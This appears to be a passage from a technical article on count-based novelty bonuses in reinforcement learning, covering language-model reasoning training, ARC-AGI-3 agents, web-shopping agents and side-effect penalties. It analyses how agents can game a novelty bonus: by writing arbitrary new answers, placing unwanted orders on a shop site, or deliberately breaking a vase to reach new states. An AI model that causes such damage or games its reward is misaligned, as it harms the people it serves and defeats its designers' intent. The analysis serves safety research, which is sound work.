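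This method would also fail if the network could learn a separate prediction for every text. Nearly every text occurs once, so nearly every prediction would be a list of +1s and −1s with a mean square of 1. The count is useful only because the network gives similar outputs for texts it represents similarly. A second copy of the language model reads the response token by token. For each token, the coin-flipping network receives the numbers in the copy's last hidden layer, which a language model normally uses to predict the next token. φ is therefore whatever similarity that layer encodes, much as similarity was implicit in the density model's probabilities.

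After some initial training, this network gave its highest values to unusual lines of reasoning, specialized mathematical terms, and Python code with its supposed output. The code is irrelevant because the model could not run it.

### From the count to the training signal

Zhang and colleagues derive their bonus from the fact that the next state is always known, which leaves only the reward uncertain. They take the variance of that uncertainty to be proportional to 1/N(s). Variances add up along a response, so the bonus uses the square root of the summed 1/N values. Adding 1/√N at each step instead would overstate the uncertainty of long responses. For 100 steps with a variance of 1 each, it would give 100 rather than 10.

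In practice, the program filters the tokens before adding anything up. In the mathematics experiments, it keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest values in each response, drops isolated ones, and removes code and other irrelevant content. The bonus for a response of l tokens is

B = √((1/l) Σ ‖f(sᵢ)‖²/d)

where the sum runs over the tokens it has kept. If it keeps 30 of 100 tokens and each has a pseudo-count of 4, B is √(0.3 × 0.25), about 0.27. With pseudo-counts of 25, B is about 0.11. Dividing by l means that a response doesn't earn more just for being longer.

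Zhang and colleagues then use the bonus in GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of responses to the same problem. GRPO gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Responses with positive advantages become more likely. If four of eight responses are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the others have −1. Zhang and colleagues raise the advantage of responses whose B is above the group's average, by up to 0.4 for each standard deviation. A response one standard deviation above average can move from +1 to +1.4, or from −1 to −0.6. A cap limits the increase to half the size of the original advantage, so a wrong answer's advantage stays negative.

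By the printed formula, the cap also removes the bonus when all eight responses to a problem are wrong, because every advantage is then 0 and the cap is half the advantage. Different approaches are most needed on these problems, but the bonus can help with them only indirectly, through what the model learns on other problems.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematical model with 7 billion parameters, on two sets of competition problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). DAPO is a refinement of GRPO. "Solved" means at least one of 256 attempts was correct.

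| Training | AIME 2024, accuracy | AIME 2024, solved | AIME 2025, accuracy | AIME 2025, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% | 76.7% | 11.2% | 50.0% |
| GRPO with bonus | 29.6% | 80.0% | 13.4% | 60.0% |
| DAPO | 31.9% | 76.7% | 16.5% | 56.7% |
| DAPO with bonus | 35.2% | 83.3% | 18.4% | 60.0% |

Each set has only 30 problems, so the rise from 50% to 60% means three more problems solved. Across six benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 40.5% to 42.2% with GRPO and from 42.2% to 44.9% with DAPO.

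They also depend on the filters. When Zhang and colleagues removed the filter for irrelevant content, accuracy with GRPO fell to 38.9%, below the result with no bonus. Hidden-layer novelty was therefore not a good guide by itself, and people had to specify which kinds to ignore.

In a second experiment, a different model learned to write database queries. On a test set of unfamiliar databases, the original model found a correct query within 16 attempts for 94.6% of the questions. This fell to 82.9% after GRPO and to 85.6% with the bonus. The bonus recovered less than a quarter of the loss, although accuracy on a single attempt rose from 74.7% to 78.0%.

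### Counting final answers

Song and colleagues ignore the reasoning and count only the final answer. For an answer a to a question x, the bonus is

b = min(1, 1/√N(x, a))

where N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. Answers that are mathematically equal share a count, so 0.5 and 1/2 are the same item. This makes an ordinary table practical, because even a large sample of responses contained fewer than 50 different answers per question on average.

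The model could exploit such a bonus by reasoning as usual and then writing an arbitrary new number as its answer. To prevent this, Song and colleagues apply the training update to the reasoning but not to the final answer.

The plain count improved results on the training questions but not consistently on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus keeps leading the model back to answers already found to be wrong. An answer to a mathematical question is always right or always wrong, so trying it again adds no information, whereas a second try on a slot machine with random payoffs does. This objection applies less directly to Zhang and colleagues' count, because an unfinished solution can still end in different answers.

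One remedy is to subtract a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus for its first three occurrences, nothing for the fourth and a penalty after that. If every response in a group is correct, the program sets the bonus to zero, since the penalty would otherwise discourage the model from repeating the right answer.

A second remedy resets the count with each batch of responses to a question and penalizes a response in proportion to how many others in the batch give the same answer. The two remedies differ much as lifetime and episodic counts do. A lifetime count would let the model give the same rare answer eight times in one batch, while a batch count would let it give the same eight answers in every batch without ever finding a ninth.

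The table shows average results on four sets of test problems, after training on the harder of two main question sets. "One attempt" is accuracy at the best point in training, and "32 attempts" is the share of problems solved at least once at the end of training.

| Bonus | Llama, one attempt | Llama, 32 attempts | Qwen, one attempt | Qwen, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8% | 36.2% | 40.3% | 58.0% |
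| Answer count | 21.4% | 38.8% | 39.7% | 58.0% |
| Answer count minus a constant | 24.3% | 39.3% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| Penalty for repeats in the batch | 22.9% | 41.0% | 41.3% | 59.4% |

Subtracting a constant gave the best single attempts, and the batch penalty preserved the most variety. The figures are averages over three runs, and some differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

Song and colleagues also prove when counting answers should help. They consider K possible solutions that lead to only m different answers, with the reward depending on the answer alone. If learning about one solution reveals nothing about others with the same answer, the number of solutions the learner must search may still grow with K. If seeing an answer once lets the learner recognize every solution that leads to it, the total loss grows only as √(mT log T) over T attempts. A coarse φ therefore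 reduces the search only if the learner generalizes across the solutions that φ groups together.

### One problem under four rules

Suppose a model has often answered how many handshakes there are when ten people all shake hands with each other, always by adding 9 + 8 + … + 1 to get 45. It now produces three new responses. The first presents the same sum in different words. The second calculates 10 × 9/2, which also gives 45. The third calculates 10 × 9 without halving it and gives 90.

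*SuS* (Kashirskiy and Makarov, 2026) proposes a reward based on "strategy", a learned list of 128 numbers meant to capture how the model approaches a problem. Its algorithm for language models adds two terms. The first is the distance between the lists for the question and the response. The second is how far the result, right or wrong, differs from a prediction of the model's success on that question. Only correct responses receive the bonus.

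| Response | Exact text | Final answer | Hidden layer | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sum, reworded | New | Familiar | Nearly familiar, if the layer represents meaning | About the same bonus as before |
| New method, 45 | New | Familiar | Probably newer | More only if its list is further from the question's |
| New wrong answer, 90 | New | New | Depends on the reasoning, not the answer | No bonus |

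If 45 has occurred 100 times and 90 once, the plain answer count gives bonuses of 0.1 and 1. Subtracting 0.5 turns these into −0.4 and +0.5, so a new method of reaching 45 gets no credit for being new, while the mistaken answer 90 does. The harm is limited because Song and colleagues multiply the bonus by 0.1 or 0.2. If seven of eight responses are correct, the wrong one has an advantage of about −2.6, and a bonus of 0.1 hardly changes that. If all eight are wrong, however, the advantages are zero and the bonus decides which answers become more likely. Zhang and colleagues' bonus vanishes in this case.

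The strategy reward isn't a count, and neither of its terms checks whether the model has used a method before. The two correct methods get the same surprise term, since both answer the same question correctly. The paper's main text defines the first term as similarity, which rewards staying with a strategy, but its algorithm uses one minus the similarity, which rewards moving away from it. It is unclear which version produced the results. A small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 12.1% to 14.2% on one attempt and from 37.1% to 46.8% within five. The test had 200 problems, so the first gain is about four problems.

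All these rewards are for acting, because the model writes every state it visits, but its actions change only the text. When the model or any other agent works on a screen, seeking observations is again different from changing the world.

### Frames as states in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. A preview competition in the summer of 2025 used three public games and three private ones. The agent sees a frame of 64 × 64 pixels in 16 colours, and its only feedback is a signal when it completes a level.

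*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) treats each frame as a state, ignoring the status bar. The bar counts down the steps before the level restarts, which would make every frame new, as MiniHack's clock did. The program therefore masks areas that are probably status bars and computes a hash code from the rest. Unlike a SimHash code, which similar images can share, this code is meant to identify one exact image.

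Each code becomes a node in a graph, and each action the agent has tried becomes a link from one node to another. The agent then follows three rules in order:

1. If the current state has an untested action of high priority, try it.
2. Otherwise, take the shortest known route to a state that has one.
3. If no such state is within reach, accept actions of lower priority.

The agent records only whether it has tested each action in a given state, which is the simplest form of state-action count. As in Go-Explore, it returns to a promising state before exploring, but it has to get there by taking actions in the game instead of reloading a saved state. Some games let the player click on any of 4,096 pixels, so the agent divides the frame into areas of a single colour and ranks them by size, shape and colour to try likely buttons first.

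With 4,000 actions per game, the method solved 10 levels of the private games, compared with six for random actions and five for an entry based on the language model GPT-4.1. Preferring untested actions only in the current state did not produce this gain, so the routes to untested actions in distant states were important. In full eight-hour runs, the method solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels across all six games.

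The mask also merges states that behave differently. The same action in the same node has its usual effect with 50 steps left but restarts the level with one step left. In one game, some objects refill the step counter, and the graph can't record that effect. In the official evaluation, a separate programming error left actions that caused a reset marked as untested, so the agent kept choosing them. It solved 12 private levels there, compared with a median of 16 in the later full runs.

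Other entries looked for changes instead of new states. The winner, StochasticGoose, trained a neural network during play to predict which actions would change the frame. In one game, it clicked nearly 350 times with no effect before it learned where clicking worked. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) gives the official results on the private games. The score compares the number of actions an agent needed on each level with the number a human needed.

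| Entry | Method | Levels | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Prefers actions likely to change the frame | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Graph of frames, without actions that loop or change nothing | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Rudakov and colleagues | Graph of masked frames | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

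Looking for frame changes spares the agent useless clicks on the background. But the rule treats all changes alike, so a button that opens the exit ranks no higher than one that undoes the last move. The approach also needs many actions. Fluxonian solved far fewer levels than Blind Squirrel but scored higher because it took about a tenth as many actions. ARC Prize concluded that some preview games were too easy to solve by random search and planned to make later games more resistant to it. According to Scarfe, who interviewed the StochasticGoose team for a podcast, the approach collapsed once the organizers scored efficiency.

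The leading methods have since changed. The same team won a prize for entries up to June 30, 2026, with a system that ARC Prize (2026) describes as a small language model that plays by writing and running Python. That design is closer to Fluxonian's than to StochasticGoose's. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organizers changed the human baseline to reflect more typical play, so scores from different dates are not always comparable.

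### Pages and records as states

Song and colleagues tested only single-response tasks, and they expect exploration to matter more when a model acts over many turns. An agent that uses a web browser acts over many turns and can make changes that last after its session ends, so the choice of φ has consequences outside the training program.

If a language-model agent exploring an online shop receives a bonus for new states, the designer could count page addresses, screen images, or the shop's records of baskets, orders and saved details.

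| Event | Page address | Screen image | Shop's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advertisement changes | No | Yes | No |
| The agent opens another product page | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent empties the basket | Not if the address stays the same | Yes | Yes |
| The agent places an order | Yes, if the confirmation has its own address | Yes | Yes |

The screen count has the same weakness as the camera at the window, because advertisements keep supplying new images. The count of records rewards only changes to the account, including changes the customer doesn't want.

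A bonus based on address counts, like one based on position counts, rewards the agent for travelling to new places. On many websites it can also reward the agent for filling the site with unwanted records, because some actions create new addresses. If every order gets a confirmation page with its own number in the address, even a repeat of an earlier order leads to a new address. Once the agent has visited all the product pages, placing orders may be the easiest way left to reach new addresses. The same applies to comments, support requests and shared documents.

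Removing the number from the address before counting would make all confirmation pages count as one item, so the bonus for further orders would fade. It would also merge product pages whose addresses differ only by a number. The designer therefore has to know which numbers identify things that already existed and which identify things the agent created.

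## Irreversible changes under different counts

The room with the vase is small enough to calculate the bonus each kind of count gives for an irreversible change. Suppose the robot has visited each of 100 positions 100 times with the vase intact. The bonus is 1/√n, where n is the count including the present visit. The robot then visits each position once more, with the vase either still intact or broken just before this last tour. The figures are illustrative arithmetic, not experimental results.

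| What the program counts | Tour with the vase intact | Tour with the vase broken |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 9.95 | 9.95 |
| Position and vase together | 9.95 | 100 |
| Position and vase separately, bonuses added | 10.9 | 28.5 |
| Changes | Bonus for the moves | The same, plus 1 for the break |

The next visit to a position with 100 earlier visits gives a bonus of 1/√101, about 0.0995, so one such visit to each of 100 positions gives 9.95 in total. The position count ignores the vase, so these bonuses are the same whether or not it is broken. Under the joint count, the robot has never been anywhere in the room with the vase broken, so the first visit to each position after the break gives the full bonus of 1. A single lasting change makes every familiar position count as new, as taking a key did in Go-Explore's cells.

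Separate counts limit this effect. If the vase is intact, the "intact" counter rises from 10,000 to 10,100 during the tour, and the bonuses total just under 1. If the vase is broken, the "broken" counter starts from zero and gives bonuses of 1, 0.71, 0.58 and so on, which total 18.6 over the tour.

A change count adds only the bonus for the break itself, since the robot's later moves are changes it has counted before. This assumes the program computes changes from the robot's position and the condition of the vase. If it subtracts camera images instead, driving past the pieces can produce more new changes.

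When the method counts images, the reward depends on how many positions the damage is visible from. If the robot takes one picture at each position on the tour and the pieces appear in 30 of them, it receives a reward of 30 for the new images and about 7 for the other images.

### Changes that can be undone

The joint count gives the same bonus for a change that the robot can undo. If the room had a light switch instead of a vase, turning the light off for the first time would also raise the value of the next tour from 9.95 to 100, even though the robot could later turn the light back on.

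Under a joint count, other changeable objects also increase the reward for breaking the vase. If the room has a switch and a vase, and the robot has toured it 100 times with the light on and 100 times with it off, breaking the vase creates 200 new combinations. With ten switches, there would be 1,024 new combinations at each position. Under separate counts, breaking the vase starts only one new counter, however many switches there are.

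### When a bonus-maximizer breaks the vase

A robot that breaks the vase loses any bonuses left in the intact room, so its total bonus depends on when it breaks the vase. Suppose it starts with all joint counts at zero and has time for 200 complete tours.

| When it breaks the vase | Total bonus |
|---|---|
| Never | 2,686 |
| Before the first tour | 2,686 |
| After the first tour | 2,779 |
| After 100 tours | 3,718 |

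Breaking the vase at the start earns no more reward than never breaking it, because either way the robot makes all 200 tours in one condition. A robot that looks only one tour ahead breaks the vase after its first tour, since the reward for the next tour is 100 with the vase broken and 70.7 with it intact. A far-sighted robot makes 100 tours before breaking the vase and 100 after, for a total reward of 3,718. If the room had a light switch instead of a vase, the robot could earn the same total by changing the light after every tour.

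Discounting brings forward the best time to break the vase. Over an unlimited run in which each tour is weighted 1% less than the one before, that time is after 37 tours. With the more usual discount factor of 0.99 per step, it is after the first tour. Without discounting, every plan for an unlimited run has an infinite total bonus, as in the alarm machine of Viteri and colleagues. A robot that leaves the vase alone for dozens of tours may therefore be maximizing a bonus that will eventually make breaking it the better choice.

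These plans assume that the robot has the counts and can predict what breaking the vase would do. Giving it the counts as input, as Creus Castanyer and colleagues propose, would also help it choose when to break the vase. A robot that learns only by trial and error, in a single life without resets, cannot learn the value of breaking its only vase until it has done so.

A position count can also reward an irreversible act if the act leads to a new position. Suppose that after the 100 tours the robot can drop into a pit that it cannot leave. The next 100 steps in the pit yield a total reward of 18.6, compared with 9.95 for another tour. The total from the pit remains higher for the length of three tours but falls behind during the fourth, so only a short-sighted robot has a reason to enter. Breaking the vase leaves the robot free to move, and under a joint count the advantage of breaking it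 lasts much longer. Over the next 100 tours, the robot collects 1,859 with the vase broken and 827 with it intact.

### What resets change

If a new episode restores the vase, the robot can collect bonuses both with the vase intact and with it broken. Suppose each episode lasts one tour and the joint counts carry over between episodes. After 100 tours with the vase intact, the robot earns more by breaking it in each of the next 100 episodes, until the counts are equal. From then on, it earns the most by breaking the vase in about half of the episodes.

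If the counts also reset, the incentive to break the vase never fades. In every episode of two tours, leaving the vase intact yields a reward of 171, and breaking it between the tours yields 200. Reloading saved states, as Go-Explore does, also keeps the intact room available.

A person who replaces the vase would have a similar effect. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to judge whether the agent's current state is irreversible, so the agent can request an intervention. This helps an agent that gets stuck, but under a joint count, a robot that can rely on someone to replace the vase loses less by breaking it.

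Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured how much resets matter when an irreversible change traps the agent or ends its task. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to move an object on a table and could not reach it if it fell off. As the safe margin at the table's edge shrank, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for agents trained without resets, but stayed at zero for agents trained with them. When a shelf within reach caught the falling objects, the agents trained without resets also had no runs that ended this way, although just as many objects left the table. The benchmark varied the hazard but not the exploration bonus, so it does not show how a count-based bonus would have affected the results.

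### Learning which actions are irreversible

Counts treat switches and vases alike, so an agent needs another signal to tell them apart. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) get one from the order of events, by training a network to estimate which of two observations from the same run came first. If two observations always occur in the same order, as "vase whole" and "vase broken" do, an irreversible change probably separates them. If they occur in either order about equally often, as "light on" and "light off" do, the agent can probably go back.

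Reversibility-aware exploration uses this estimate to subtract a penalty from the reward for actions that seem irreversible, while reversibility-aware control blocks actions whose estimate passes a threshold. The test environments included Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart; Turf, a grid with grass that the agent spoils by stepping on it; and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner is stuck. In the simpler synthetic tasks, the agents learned policies that never failed and reduced side effects to zero, even without access to the task's reward. The agents received no novelty bonus, so these results do not show whether the estimate could restrain an agent that gets a larger bonus for breaking things.

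In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) object that the network learns only from the agent's own behaviour. If the agent always crosses a room in one direction, the network may predict that the agent cannot return. They instead record how often the agent comes back to a state within K steps of taking a given action there. The penalty is λ(1 − Φ), where Φ is this frequency and λ is a scaling factor. They also use rollback, which returns the agent to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected.

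In CliffWalking, a grid world with a cliff beside the shortest route, the full method reduced falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average return by 55%. In Taxi, where the agent picks up and delivers a passenger, it cut illegal actions by at least 99.9% and raised the total reward by 65.7%. However, when Sorstkins and colleagues removed parts of the method, they found that the critical part was rollback, which, like reloading a simulator, cannot restore a broken vase in the real world.

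Both estimates depend on the representation, just as counts do. If the state is only the robot's position, a robot that breaks the vase and drives back has returned to the earlier state, so the break counts as reversible under Φ. If the state includes the vase, the robot never returns to the earlier state and Φ falls towards zero. If it also includes a running clock, the robot never returns to any state, and every action seems irreversible. The network can also order any two observations by comparing their clock readings.

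Shaik and Venkataraman point out another weakness of estimates based on order. Once an object is at rest on the floor, successive states are identical, so their order contains no information. A classifier cannot use them to distinguish a robot that is resting harmlessly from one that has permanently lost the object, so it has to detect the fall itself.

Some exploration methods consider whether the agent can reach a state, but not whether it can get back afterwards. *SUN* scores a possible goal higher the sooner the agent can reach it, and divides that score by the goal's visit count, so an unreachable goal scores zero. Suppose that in an earlier episode the robot made a single visit to a corner with the vase broken. With a discount factor of 0.99, that goal scores about 0.90 if it is ten steps away, while an intact spot one step away with 100 visits scores about 0.01. The robot's inability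 to return to the intact room does not lower the broken-vase goal's score.

### A bonus and a penalty for the same change

A side-effect penalty charges the agent for unwanted changes to its environment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many states an agent can no longer reach. They compare the current state s with a baseline state s₀, which shows how things would be if the agent had not acted. The measure is

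d(s; s₀) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s₀; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| states x. In its simplest form, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can eventually get from s to x and 0 if it cannot. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus w·d, where w is the weight of the penalty. (A discounted version of R also penalizes reversible changes, because undoing them takes time.)

The room has 200 combinations of position and vase condition. The robot can reach all of them while the vase is intact but only 100 once it is broken, so breaking the vase gives d = 100/200 = 0.5. Turning off a light gives d = 0. Unlike the count, the penalty therefore distinguishes breaking the vase from turning off a light.

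For the vase, though, the bonus and the penalty work against each other, because the joint count rewards 100 unvisited combinations and the penalty applies to 100 lost ones. If the program applies the penalty once, when the vase breaks, w has to exceed 180 to cancel the extra 90 that the robot receives on its next tour, and 2,064 to cancel the extra 1,032 over the next 100 tours. Krakovna and colleagues want a weight that stops an agent from breaking a vase to save a few steps but still lets it break eggs for an omelette. A weight large enough to cancel the novelty bonus may also stop it from breaking the eggs.

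A one-time penalty for breaking the vase may only delay the break. In the unlimited run with a 1% discount per tour, a penalty of 800 moves the best time to break it from 37 tours to 142. Preventing the break entirely takes a penalty of about 1,640, which is the full discounted value of a fresh room.

The choice of baseline determines whether the penalty recurs. With a stepwise baseline, which is the state that would have followed without the last action, the program penalizes each change once. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted, the program subtracts 0.5w for the broken vase at every later step, and this penalty eventually exceeds the shrinking bonus. But this baseline can also cause harm. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then put it back and let it break, because the vase would have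 broken if the agent had done nothing.

Their experiments in small grid worlds support relative reachability. In one, the agent had to move a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushed the box irreversibly into a corner. The agent took this unsafe route when the penalty depended only on whether the baseline was still reachable, but behaved near-optimally with relative reachability, averaged over 20 runs. The agents had no count bonus and explored through random actions that became rarer during training.

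A position bonus could still make the penalty more accurate by encouraging exploration, without rewarding the damage. In the experiments, the program learned R from observed transitions and at first treated different states as unreachable from one another. If a robot has explored only ten positions when it breaks the vase, it loses only ten states that it knows how to reach, so d is 0.05 instead of 0.5.

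The bonus and the penalty need not use the same representation.

| Bonus counts | Penalty covers | Effect of breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Position | No bonus or penalty |
| Position and vase | Position and vase | Bonus and penalty |
| Position and vase | Position | Bonus only |
| Position | Position and vase | Penalty only |

The third combination is the most dangerous, and it could result from trying to save computation. Calculating reachability between all pairs of states is practical only in small worlds, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states. If those states differ only in position, the robot can still reach all of them after breaking the vase. A finely divided count would then reward damage that the penalty does not measure.

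No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine a count bonus with a side-effect penalty of this kind. *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes close with an experiment where an agent must reach a target while avoiding certain states. The agent succeeded with an exploration bonus, but a version without the bonus had not reached the target after 1,000 iterations. However, the designers specified the forbidden states in advance, so the agent did not have to recognize a side effect. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses how to choose the weight. It builds on attainable utility preservation, a generalization of relative reachability that penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals, and adjusts the weight during operation to limit how often violations occur.

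A much earlier method, from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), maximizes an exploration bonus only over policies that keep the agent able to return, so it doesn't need to weigh the two terms against each other. Finding the best such policy is computationally intractable in general, so the method finds one that is guaranteed safe but may explore less than it could. It still explored better than classical methods in tests that included a model of Martian terrain. If "return" means returning to the same position with the vase intact, this constraint would rule out breaking the vase in the room, however large the bonus. It would also rule out useful irreversible changes, such as making an omelette.
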